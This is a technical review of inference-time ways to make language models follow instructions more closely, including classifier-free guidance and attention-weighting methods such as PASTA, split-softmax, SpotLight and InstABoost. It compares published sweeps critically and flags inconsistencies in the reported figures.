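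A default system prompt is useful when the model's habits keep it from following the target prompt. Dong and colleagues used one to push models away from their usual helpful manner, for example when the target prompt was for a weak student's answers. But guidance then pushes against whatever the default prompt encourages. If that includes careful explanations, they may get worse even though the target instruction isn't about them.

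A negative prompt names the behaviour to avoid. In image generation this can be a few keywords, such as "bad quality, deformed", but a chatbot usually needs an instruction. For an assistant that should decline off-topic questions, Dong and colleagues used a baseline describing "an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role". *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar safety methods, in which a reverse prompt draws out harmful answers and the software penalises the tokens that this prompt makes more likely.

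The same γ often pushes harder with a negative prompt. In the rice example, the instruction raises B's probability from 10% to 30%, a ratio of 3. If a baseline telling the assistant to be cold lowered B to 2%, the ratio would be 15, and B's score at γ = 2 would be five times as high. Baselines compared at a single γ can therefore differ in the strength of the push as well as its kind. Sweeping γ for each baseline and comparing the curves is fairer.

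Negative prompts can also fail when a model trained to be polite or safe refuses to act out the bad behaviour. The baseline run then predicts a refusal, and guidance pushes the answer away from refusing. For a safety instruction, that is the reverse of what the developer wanted. A developer can check for this by reading some answers that the model writes under the negative prompt alone before using that prompt as a baseline.

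### How this differs from lowering the temperature

Temperature is a more familiar setting that also changes the probabilities before the software picks a token. The software divides every logit by the temperature, which raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities. The guidance formula with γ = 2 also squares p, but then divides the result by q.

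In the rice example, a temperature of 0.5 gives A 66%, B 24%, C 10% and D 0.03%, which puts the leading token further ahead but keeps the order the same. Guidance at γ = 2 lowers A from 50% to 17%, because A is less likely with the instruction than without it. Temperature uses only one prediction, so it can't separate a word that is likely because of the instruction from one that is likely anyway. Lowering the temperature makes the model's output more predictable, which may or may not make its tone warmer.

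Guidance would be the same as lowering the temperature if the baseline q gave every token an equal probability. Dividing by q would then leave the proportions unchanged, and guidance at γ = 2 would match a temperature of 0.5. Ho and Salimans compared guidance for images with low-temperature sampling because both give up variety for more typical results. The comparison describes the results fairly, but the two methods select different tokens.

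Temperature and γ also interact. At γ = 2 without a threshold, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of D from 41% to 50%, and at a temperature of zero the software picks D every time. A temperature that is harmless under ordinary decoding can therefore worsen the damage from guidance, so a sweep of γ should keep the temperature fixed.

### Cost and access

Guidance runs the model twice for each token, so Dong and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice the computation of ordinary decoding. The waiting time can less than double, because the hardware can often process the two prompts in parallel. Guidance also needs memory for two versions of the conversation. In a sweep with five settings, the setting γ = 1 needs one run per token, so the whole sweep takes about 1.8 times as much computation as five sets of ordinary answers of the same length.

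Using a much smaller model for the baseline would avoid most of the extra computation. Li and colleagues did this on purpose, comparing a 13-billion-parameter model with a 125-million-parameter one. But the difference would then include everything the larger model does better, so the scale would no longer measure the strength of one instruction.

Access to the model is a harder limit, because the software needs the logits from both runs before every token and has to choose the token itself. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, so Dong and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Companies that sell access to closed models typically return finished text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

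A short list of probabilities isn't enough to calculate guidance, because the tokens that an instruction boosts most are often rare under the baseline prompt and may be missing from the baseline list. Without their baseline probability q, the ratio can't be calculated. A developer would also have to send two requests for every token, and the service would have to continue the partial answer exactly. Unless the company offers guidance as a setting, someone using a closed model has to vary the prompt instead.

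## What happened when guidance scales were turned up

Researchers have run guidance sweeps on open-weight models, many of them small and now several years old. A little guidance usually raised adherence. Stronger guidance brought smaller gains or reduced adherence, and quality often fell where researchers measured it. The scale at which this began differed a lot between models, tasks and baseline prompts.

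### Early results on chatbots, arithmetic and code

Sanchez and colleagues tested GPT4All by combining unusual system prompts, such as a request to answer in rap, with 46 user questions. For each combination, the chatbot wrote one ordinary answer and one at a guidance scale picked at random from 1 to 6. Its best result for following the system prompt was at γ = 3, where raters preferred the guided answer 75% of the time. The scale of 1 was a useful control because it gave some raters two ordinary answers to compare, which shows how far the percentages can stray from 50% by chance.

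Sanchez and colleagues first reported that relevance fell from γ = 4 upward, but in the 2024 version of the paper they described it as constant, based on the same votes. There were too few votes at each scale to show which description is right.

A scale of 3 worked here, although most of the study's other prompts did best below 2. The baseline prompt may explain much of the difference. For GPT4All, the baseline was the default system prompt, which could differ from the target prompt by only a word or two, such as "an appropriate response" instead of "a sad response". The model's predictions from the two prompts were probably similar for most tokens, so the scale had little difference to multiply. In the question-answering tests, the baseline dropped almost the whole prompt, so the same scale could make a much bigger change.

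Two open models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, wrote out their reasoning steps before answering GSM8K arithmetic problems. Above γ = 1.5, their accuracy fell because the quality of those steps declined. The answers stayed readable, so a tester who checked only their format would have seen no reason to stop raising the scale.

This result raises the question of how much guidance reasoning models tolerate, since they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Mu and colleagues tested two of them in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, but without guidance. A tester could try guiding only the final answer, but the reasoning may have already determined the answer by then.

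Sanchez and colleagues also used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that a program marks by running the code. CodeGen-350M, a small model built for Python, gave these results at a temperature of 0.2:

| Guidance scale (γ) | Problems solved in one attempt (%) | Problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 18.3 |
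| 1.75 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |

The gain at γ = 1.1 is about one problem out of 164, so it could easily be luck. The loss at γ = 2 is about four problems with a single attempt and seven with 100 attempts. The 100-attempt score fell with each increase in γ, probably because guidance makes the attempts more alike. If all 100 attempts use the same approach and it is wrong, they all fail. In another test, Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance at γ = 1.5 concentrated the probability on fewer tokens, which fits this explanation.

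The early losses in the 100-attempt score may not be reliable. At a temperature of 0.6, the score rose from 23.7% to 25.5% at γ = 1.1 and fell clearly below its starting point only at γ = 2, where it was 20.1%.

The study also lists results for CodeGen models with 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but the two sets of scores are identical to the last decimal at every guidance scale and all three temperatures. The 2024 version has the same duplication. At least one set must be a copying error, and there is no way to tell which, so neither is safe to use.

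HumanEval alone gives an incomplete picture. In another test, the researchers asked CodeGen-350M 1,600 times at each of two scales to write a function that draws a red square and returns it as a particular type of data. It returned the right type in 18% of attempts at γ = 1 and 34% at γ = 2. So γ = 2 nearly doubled adherence on this one prompt but lowered the model's HumanEval score by about a fifth.

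Whether guidance seems to help or harm can depend on the capability test. LLaMA-65B did better at γ = 1.5 than at γ = 1 on six of nine standard tests and worse on the other three. For example, its score rose from 79.1% to 84.0% at predicting the last word of a passage and fell from 73.3% to 71.8% on trivia questions. All four LLaMA models did worse on those same three tests. The difference can't depend only on whether the answer is in the prompt or the model has to recall it, because BoolQ, one of the three tests that got worse, supplies a passage with each question.

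### Llama before and after more training

Mu and colleagues raised the scale from γ = 1 to γ = 2 in steps of 0.1 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from 2024. They repeated the sweep on a version they had trained further to follow system prompts. This training included preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The baseline left out the whole system prompt, and the plausibility threshold was 0.1.

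The table shows the percentage of cases each version passed on System-IFEval and two other tests. The handwritten test has 239 messages that either fit or conflict with a realistic system prompt. The distractor test uses the same system prompts but fills the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks.

| γ | System-IFEval: original | System-IFEval: tuned | Handwritten: original | Handwritten: tuned | Distractors: original | Distractors: tuned |
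|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| 1.1 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 50.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 82.9 |
| 1.2 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 50.2 | 67.4 | 72.2 | 82.7 |
| 1.5 | 75.5 | 85.1 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| 1.7 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 67.4 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| 1.9 | 77.2 | 84.7 | 54.8 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| 2.0 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 55.6 | 66.1 | 76.8 | 83.9 |

Most of the original model's improvement came by γ = 1.2 on System-IFEval and by γ = 1.5 on the distractor test. Both curves are flat after that. The highest System-IFEval score is at γ = 1.9, but its 95% interval (73.4% to 81.1%) contains every score from γ = 1.2 upwards. A user who cared about both tests could stop at 1.5. The gain on the handwritten test is less certain, because the intervals at γ = 1 and γ = 1.7 overlap and 1.7 is the best of ten guided settings.

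Some of the gain may come from the plausibility threshold. On both System-IFEval and the distractor test, the largest single increase, more than five points, is from γ = 1 to γ = 1.1. The 66.6% at γ = 1 is also the model's score in the study's ordinary tests, so the researchers probably ran that setting without the threshold. A run at γ = 1 with the threshold on would show whether the threshold contributes to the gain.

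Mu and colleagues varied the threshold separately and concluded that it brings modest gains. But they ran that sweep on the tuned model, where guidance made little difference, so their results don't show how much the threshold matters when guidance has a large effect.

None of the changes in the tuned model's scores can be distinguished from chance. The training data may explain why. Some of its pairs contrast a good answer with an answer to the same request under looser constraints or a different system prompt. Guidance relies on a similar contrast, so the tuned model may have already learned most of what guidance could add. The original model's best score with guidance on System-IFEval, 77.2%, is below the tuned model's 84.0% without it. Models trained more thoroughly on system prompts may therefore gain less from guidance than the original Llama did.

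Moving the constraints to the start of the user's message gave the original model a similar score, 77.9%, without guidance. So guidance may mainly have made up for this model's weak response to system messages. If a developer can move the instruction, that is worth trying before guidance, which requires two runs per token.

None of the three tests measures quality separately from rule-following, so the sweep can't show whether answers were less accurate or useful at γ = 1.5 than at γ = 1.

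### Five models at three scales

Dong and colleagues used fewer scales but more models and more kinds of instruction. They used a default system prompt as the baseline and no plausibility threshold. These are the percentages of IFEval instructions that each model followed under strict scoring:

| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
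| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.4 | 73.9 |

All five models improved at γ = 2, and four of them fell below their unguided score at γ = 3. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points at γ = 2, but the scores in their table give 3.1. Llama accounts for most of that, and the other four models gained only 1.7 points on average. They also concluded that models with low unguided scores benefit most, but the models with the two lowest gained the least.

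The smaller gains could be chance. Qwen-2.5-7B's gain is 10 instructions out of 834. Olmo's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 318, not 834, so the researchers may have tested it on a smaller set. Its gain would then be 8 instructions. But all five models improved, which makes it more likely that guidance had some effect.

At γ = 2, Llama's score rose by 8.5 points both in this study and in Mu and colleagues' sweep. The result looks solid because the two studies agree despite using different baselines and scoring. However, Llama also seems unusually responsive to guidance, so a developer who read only its results would expect far too much from Qwen.

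Some of the loss at γ = 3 is less serious than it seems. Qwen-2.5-7B fell by 3.5 points under strict scoring but only 0.4 under loose scoring, which allows things like an extra opening line. It probably still obeyed most of the constraints but added something around the answer. Qwen-2.5-14B lost 5.9 points under strict scoring and 7.7 under loose scoring, so it followed fewer constraints.

### Guidance changes which wording is best

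Dong and colleagues also applied guidance to the five ways of writing the IFEval constraints, again with Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Version | Strict accuracy at γ = 1 (%) | Strict accuracy at γ = 2 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 63.8 | 65.0 | 1.2 |
| Emphatic | 62.6 | 67.0 | 4.4 |
| Structured | 62.5 | 66.9 | 4.4 |
| Concise | 57.6 | 65.7 | 8.2 |
| Sentences | 56.8 | 68.6 | 11.8 |

Guidance roughly halved the gap between the best and worst versions, from 7.0 points to 3.6. The paper describes the gains as consistent, at 5.4 to 7.2 points, but in its table they range from 1.2 to about 12.

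With guidance, the list went from the best version to the worst, and the running sentences went from worst to best. Dong and colleagues recommend writing a good prompt first and then adding guidance. On these results, a developer who did that would pick the list and reach 65.0%, when the running sentences would have reached 68.6%. It would be safer to try each promising wording at more than one scale. The 3.6-point gap is only 30 instructions, so the final order could change in a repeat.

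Dong and colleagues used the list version in their main experiment, and that version gained the least. The choice of wording may therefore partly explain the small gains for the Qwen models.

### Acting as a weak or strong student

Another of Dong and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring both adherence and capability. They told each model to solve GSM8K problems as a student who was bad at mathematics, then as one who was good at it. A weak student should get a low score, so for that role a fall in accuracy counts as better adherence. For a strong student, any fall is damage. The table shows accuracy at γ = 1, 2 and 3:

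| Model | Weak student (%) | Strong student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0, 46.5, 30.0 | 91.0, 89.5, 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0, 31.5, 11.0 | 92.5, 90.0, 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5, 44.5, 21.5 | 95.0, 96.5, 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0, 12.5, 12.5 | 83.5, 75.5, 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0, 13.0, 10.5 | 89.0, 88.0, 81.5 |

Without guidance, the Qwen models hardly played the weak student at all. Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91.0% of the problems in that role, compared with 92.5% as the strong student. At γ = 2, it adhered to the weak-student role much more closely, scoring 31.5%, and lost little capability, with its strong-student score falling by 2.5 points.

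Raising γ from 2 to 3 gives a much worse trade-off. Averaged over the five models, weak-student accuracy fell by another 12.5 points, but strong-student accuracy also fell by 10.2 points. For Llama, the increase brought no gain, since the weak student's score stayed at 12.5% while the strong student's dropped from 75.5% to 65.5%.

Some of the apparent improvement in the model's imitation of a weak student at γ = 3 may be damage from strong guidance. If strong guidance makes a model worse at arithmetic even when it is told to do well, the model will also make more mistakes when it plays the weak student. Accuracy doesn't distinguish mistakes a struggling student would plausibly make from nonsense, so anyone building a practice tool for teachers would have to read the answers or have a judge rate how believable the mistakes are.

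The two students' scores also come from different system prompts, so they don't form an adherence-versus-quality curve for either instruction. To draw one for the weak student, a tester could measure quality by something the role shouldn't affect, such as whether the answer is readable and addresses the right problem.

### Guidance can overshoot a target

Some instructions ask for a particular level instead of as much of something as possible. Dong and colleagues told models to write as people of different ages and compared the text with a target school grade. They used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the grade from the length of words and sentences. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B's essays:

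| Role | Target grade | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-year-old | 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 12-year-old | 7 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 18-year-old, one prompt | 12 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| 18-year-old, another prompt | 12 | 12.1 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 25-year-old graduate | 16 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 14.4 |

Guidance worked very well for the 12-year-old and helped somewhat with the 6-year-old. But for one of the 18-year-old prompts, the essay was already on target without guidance, and guidance made it more than three grades too simple. The graduate's essays also moved away from their target. This happens because guidance pushes the text further from the baseline regardless of where the target is.

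This doesn't show in the average across the five models, where the distance from the target appears to improve steadily, from 2.7 grades at γ = 1 to 2.2 at γ = 2 and 2.1 at γ = 3. When an instruction has a target level, a tester should plot each target separately and record whether the output lands above or below it. The formula also measures only how simple the text is, so a string of short, pointless sentences could match the target for a 6-year-old.

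### Does the best scale rise with conflict?

Dong and colleagues argue that an instruction needs more guidance when it conflicts with the model's training. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, capable and articulate. A chatbot can avoid commas and still be all of these, so a low guidance scale should be enough for that instruction. Acting as a weak student conflicts with the training, so it should need a higher scale. If this is right, a developer could estimate a good scale before running any tests.

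One further test bears on the claim. The researchers gave a model statements of a view or personality and measured how far its answers to a questionnaire shifted to match. Here are the best of the three scales for this and the other tests, leaving aside the refusal of off-topic questions:

| Test | Conflict with training, according to Dong and colleagues | Best scale |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval constraints | Low | γ = 2 for all five models |
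| Adopting a view from one statement | High | γ = 3 for all five models |
| Acting as a weak student | High | γ = 3 for four models, a tie between 2 and 3 for Llama |
| Writing at a reading level | High | γ = 3 for four models, 2 for Qwen-2.5-32B |

The pattern mostly fits the claim, apart from Llama and Qwen-2.5-32B. But the high-conflict tests may also favour γ = 3 because they don't penalise the harm it does. Damaged arithmetic helps a model pass as a weak student, and a reading-level formula doesn't measure whether an essay makes sense. IFEval, by contrast, sets exact requirements that damaged text often fails to meet.

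The researchers also sorted the tasks by their own judgment instead of measuring the conflict. The table includes only three scales, so where γ = 3 gave the best result, a higher scale might have done even better.

The reading-level results allow a fairer comparison because only the role changes and the scoring stays the same. For a 6-year-old, a role far from a chatbot's usual style, γ = 3 came closest to the target in all five models under the simpler of two prompts. For a graduate, a role much closer to that style, ordinary decoding was best. This somewhat supports the claim, but it could also just mean that a model needs a stronger push when its ordinary output is further from the target, whatever the reason.

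Distance from the target isn't a reliable guide either. Qwen-2.5-7B broke 36% of the IFEval instructions without guidance, and tripling the scale raised that share. A model that miscounts its words, for example, won't count better by following the instruction more strongly. So a developer could treat conflict as a reason to include higher scales in a sweep, but would still need the sweep to choose a scale.

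The test of adopting a view also shows the value of improving the prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.60 out of 1 with one statement and no guidance, 0.73 with one statement at γ = 3, and 0.85 with five statements and no guidance. In all five models, five statements without guidance beat one statement at γ = 3. At least in this comparison, guidance didn't fully replace the other four statements, although Dong and colleagues suggest that it lets one statement have the effect of several.

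### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models work in repeated passes, so guidance can affect every word several times. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) describes a small diffusion model trained to paraphrase questions and tested at different guidance scales. Buzzard scored quality with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a paraphrase shares with a human-written one, and measured variety by using BLEU to compare five paraphrases of the same question with each other.

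BLEU peaked at a guidance scale of γ = 2.5 and then fell. Answers became less varied as the scale rose. When asked to rephrase "How do I make money with YouTube?", the model gave five different answers at γ = 0.5, including "how can i make money the youtube?" At γ = 2.5 the answers were more grammatical, but two of the five were identical.

The gain in quality can be very small compared with the loss of variety. In a version of the model that moved each prediction to the nearest real word at every pass, going from γ = 1 to γ = 3 raised BLEU from 34.2 to 34.8 and the similarity between answers from 78.4 to 88.6. Anyone who wants a choice of paraphrases would be better off at γ = 1. The BLEU scores are somewhat inflated because Buzzard gave the model the length of the human-written answer.

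*Commitment Before Realization* covers instructions more directly. In one set of tasks, LLaDA-Instruct had to write a text containing three, four or five given words. The study counts its scale from zero, so these figures use γ = 1 plus its value:

| Words to include | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 69% | 86% | 77% | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| Four | 53% | 78% | 70% | 74% | 67% | 72% |
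| Five | 32% | 65% | 66% | 62% | 60% | 60% |

Nearly all of the benefit of guidance came by γ = 1.5, and on the hardest task guidance doubled the success rate. The study measured fluency by GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. Perplexity was lowest at γ = 1.5 on all seven subtasks that the study checked, and by γ = 5 it was 4 to 11 times its lowest value. Most of the higher scales therefore seem to have little benefit on either measure.

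In another case, adherence and fluency improved together over the whole range. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) describes guidance towards a formal grammar instead of a prompt. Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 2.5 increased the share of valid JSON, a strict data format, from 30.4% to 68.4%. Across the study's tests, perplexity under a separate language model fell from 73.6 to 60.0. But text that follows a rigid format is more predictable, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that the content improved.

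### Using more than one scale

All of these sweeps apply one scale to everything the baseline leaves out, and most keep it fixed throughout generation. Both choices can make guidance look worse than it has to. Buzzard found that in the last passes of a diffusion model, the predictions with and without the prompt are often close to the same word, so guidance mostly magnifies small errors. Reducing the scale steadily during generation allowed a higher starting value and a higher peak BLEU score, but it wasn't better at every level of variety.

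Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, trained a separate program to choose the scale at each step. On three writing tasks with diffusion language models, this balanced control and quality better than any fixed scale they compared it with. The program learned a different pattern for each task, which suggests that no single schedule suits them all. The program learns from a score for the finished text, so a flaw in that score would affect the scales it picks.

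A prompt can also have parts that need different amounts of guidance. Suppose the cooking assistant receives a recipe and an instruction to answer only from it. If the baseline leaves out both, raising γ strengthens both together. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) found that guidance against a baseline containing only the question mostly amplifies the evidence, which here would be the recipe. A developer who meant to test a stronger instruction might therefore be mainly increasing the recipe's influence without realizing it.

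The method in that paper compares the full prompt with two altered versions, one for the instruction and one for the evidence:

guided logit = full logit + a × (full logit − logit with altered instruction) + b × (full logit − logit with altered evidence)

Setting a and b to zero gives ordinary decoding. Raising only a strengthens the instruction, and raising only b strengthens the evidence. Using both takes three runs per token instead of two, and a full sweep has to cover every combination, so five values of each strength make 25 settings. A tester who only wants to vary the instruction can keep b at zero and needs only two runs per token.

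## Weighting attention towards an instruction, and comparing methods on one plot

Attention weighting makes the model draw more on the target instruction and less on the rest of the text while it computes its predictions, whereas guidance changes the predictions afterwards. Attention weighting needs only one run of the model per token and no baseline prompt. But the software has to change the model's internal computation, so attention weighting, like guidance, needs an open-weight model.

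### The instruction's share of attention

A language model has a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. Even a small Llama model has about a thousand heads.

The weights in each head add up to 100%, so adding up the weights of the instruction's tokens gives the instruction's share. Suppose the cooking assistant's rule about ounces has a 10% share in one head, and the user's question, the recipe and the answer so far have the other 90%. If the software multiplies the rule's weights by 3, they come to 30% and the total becomes 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 brings the total back to 100% and leaves the rule with 25%. For a starting share s and a multiplier M:

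new share = M × s ÷ (M × s + 1 − s)

With a multiplier of 19, the rule's share of attention rises to 68%. That leaves 32% for the question, the recipe and everything else, down from 90%.

Some papers describe adding a number to a token's attention score, from which the model calculates the weight. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that this is the same as multiplying the weight, since adding the logarithm of 3 to a score multiplies the weight by 3.

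### Four ways to raise the share

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, the oldest of the four methods. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every token outside the instruction by 0.01, which is equivalent to multiplying the instruction's weight by 100. To select the heads, the researchers steered each one by itself on several tasks and kept those that helped on all of them.

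*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces split-softmax, which raises the instruction's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, the new share is the square root of the old one, so 10% becomes 32%. A smaller k increases the share more, and k = 1 leaves it unchanged.

SpotLight sets a target share of attention for the instruction instead of a fixed multiplier. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) leave an attention head unchanged if the instruction already has the target share. Otherwise, they multiply the instruction's weight by the target divided by the current share. With a target of 30% and a current share of 10%, the multiplier is 3, but the new share is 25% because the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the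 new share always lies between target ÷ (1 + target) and the target, or between 23% and 30% in this example.

InstABoost, the simplest method, multiplies the instruction's attention weight by the same factor M in every head (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*).

The methods differ most in heads where the instruction normally has very little weight. These are the new shares that the formulas give for three starting shares:

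| Method and setting | From 10% | From 1% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, 0.01 (selected heads only) | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| SpotLight, target 0.4 | 31% | 29% | 29% |
| InstABoost, M = 3 | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |
| InstABoost, M = 19 | 68% | 16% | 2% |

SpotLight gives the instruction about the same share of attention in all three heads, which takes a multiplier of 4 in the first head and 400 in the last. InstABoost largely preserves the differences between heads. Even at M = 19, a head that gave the instruction very little attention before still gives it only 2%.

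Changing attention weights can slow the model down. Standard software is fast partly because it never stores the full table of weights, which these methods need. Zeng and colleagues report that generation can take up to 2.4 times as long. Their method avoids this slowdown by leaving the weights alone and scaling the stored information that each token contributes. It does this once, before the answer begins. Strengthening one token this way doesn't reduce another's contribution.

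Zeng and colleagues tested this with system prompts that conflicted with the user's request, strengthening the influence of the system prompt and weakening that of the request. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system prompt 4.9% of the time without help. Adding "You must always follow this constraint." raised this to 32%, and their method raised it to 92%. These scores measure only adherence, so we can't tell from them whether the method reduces quality more than the added sentence does.

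### Valid JSON with the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-J short biographies and told it to return each person's occupation as JSON. They scored the share of answers that were valid JSON and the share that also had the right occupation. The last column below divides the second score by the first:

| Method | Valid JSON (%) | Valid JSON with the right occupation (%) | Right occupation among valid answers (%) |
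|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 28.8 | 25.1 | 87 |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 84.2 | 72.7 | 86 |
| PASTA, heads that helped on all four tasks | 91.5 | 18.6 | 20 |
| PASTA, heads chosen for this task | 85.7 | 79.4 | 93 |

With the first set of heads, GPT-J followed the format best but usually gave the wrong occupation. With the second set, it produced valid JSON slightly less often but gave the correct occupation four times as often. Both PASTA settings are on the Pareto frontier, but the first is a poor choice because a program would load its output without errors and store the wrong occupation most of the time.

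In tests on LLaMA-7B, steering more heads improved adherence at first, but beyond some point accuracy and fluency fell. Steering every head did worse than the ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. They found that varying the 0.01 factor made little difference, so the number of heads is the better setting to vary in a sweep of PASTA.

### Stability in long conversations

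Li and colleagues were among the first to put several ways of strengthening a system prompt on one plot. They used LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, to study whether a chatbot keeps following its system prompt over a long conversation. Two copies of the model talked to each other for eight rounds, one as the user and one as the assistant, each with its own system prompt.

In every round, the researchers replaced the user's message with a test question, and a program scored the assistant's answer from 0 to 1. For example, if the system prompt was "Always reply in French", the question could be about visiting London, and the score was the probability a language detector gave that the answer was in French. This score, which they called "instruction stability", measures adherence.

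Stability fell over the eight rounds, and the assistant began to follow the other copy's system prompt. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level within each answer but dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues note that this shows only a correlation between the two declines, but it gave them the idea for split-softmax, which restores that share.

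Li and colleagues tested split-softmax, guidance and repetition of the system prompt before the user's messages, each at a range of settings. To measure quality, they asked the assistant MMLU questions in the fourth turn and recorded how far its accuracy fell compared with using none of the three methods. They then plotted stability against this loss in accuracy, with one point for each setting. They describe the loss as a budget and argue that two methods should be compared only at settings with similar losses.

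Split-softmax gave at least as much stability as the other two for a given loss. It roughly matched repetition when the loss was small and did better when a larger loss was acceptable.

That comparison averages over all eight rounds, which hides how each method's performance changed during the conversation. At settings where each lost about 0.5 on MMLU (presumably percentage points), guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Split-softmax did better early in the conversation, and repetition did better towards the end. So the best method depends on conversation length. Someone whose users ask only one question might prefer guidance, even though it looks weak on the averaged plot.

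Guidance may fade because both of its runs include the assistant's earlier answers, which probably leaves less difference between them to multiply.

The evidence from this study is limited. The comparison used 20 pairs of system prompts that came from only five prompts, one of each type. Some of the prompts set rules about language or answer format, and following such a rule more closely could lower an MMLU score without making the model less capable.

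The ranking may not hold for newer models either. Mu and colleagues tried split-softmax in 2025, both in its original form and on subsets of the middle layers, and saw little improvement in any configuration. In the same study, guidance clearly helped Llama 3.1 8B.

### Fluency and relevance under stronger weighting

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with PASTA, SpotLight and several kinds of activation steering, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Activation steering adds a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as it writes. One kind, DiffMean, uses the average difference between the model's internal states on examples with and without the wanted behaviour as its steering vector.

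For InstABoost they tried multipliers from 1 to 20, and for SpotLight five targets from 0.1 to 0.3. Activation steering had strengths from 0.1 to 1, while PASTA had a fixed setting. An LLM judge scored fluency and relevance from 0 to 2. The researchers then picked the setting with the highest adherence whose average fluency was at least 1, and tested it on new questions. These are the success rates in four groups of tasks, in percent:

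| Method | Expressing an emotion | Seeking power or wealth | Question answering | Avoiding toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 69.3 | 86.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| PASTA | 82.3 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 92.7 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 88.0 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

All three methods clearly helped when the instruction told the model to answer as if it felt an emotion such as sadness or anger. None beat the plain instruction at question answering or avoiding toxic text. The paper describes InstABoost as consistently better than the instruction alone, but these results show a benefit in only two of the four groups.

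The selection rule may also have inflated SpotLight's emotion score, because it set a minimum for fluency but not for relevance, which SpotLight loses at high strength.

The researchers show this by plotting adherence, fluency and relevance against strength for two tasks, expressing sadness and seeking power. As strength rose, DiffMean's fluency fell sharply. SpotLight's answers stayed fluent but soon stopped addressing the question. InstABoost lost only a little of either. The paper also gives sample answers to the question "How do you define art?", written under an instruction to express sadness:

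| Method and setting | Fluency (0–2) | Relevance (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| DiffMean, 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| SpotLight, target 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| InstABoost, M = 3 | 2 | 2 |
| InstABoost, M = 19 | 1 | 2 |

At 0.6, DiffMean repeated phrases about loss and grief in a loop. At 0.4, SpotLight's answer contained the phrase "a deep sense of sadness" and never mentioned art. InstABoost's answer at M = 19 was still about art, although it was less fluent than at M = 3.

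The judge's instructions allow a relevance score of 2 for an answer that is wrong or incomplete, as long as it attempts the question. The small losses for InstABoost therefore don't show that its answers stayed accurate.

Other work has found that activation steering can damage relevance as well as fluency. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as talking like a pirate. As they raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, the behaviour became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Average relevance was 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The steering average covers all trials, so it may include strengths that nobody would choose.

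Part of the damage may come from misdirected attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that activation steering can move attention away from the tokens a task depends on, and that this gets worse as steering strength increases.

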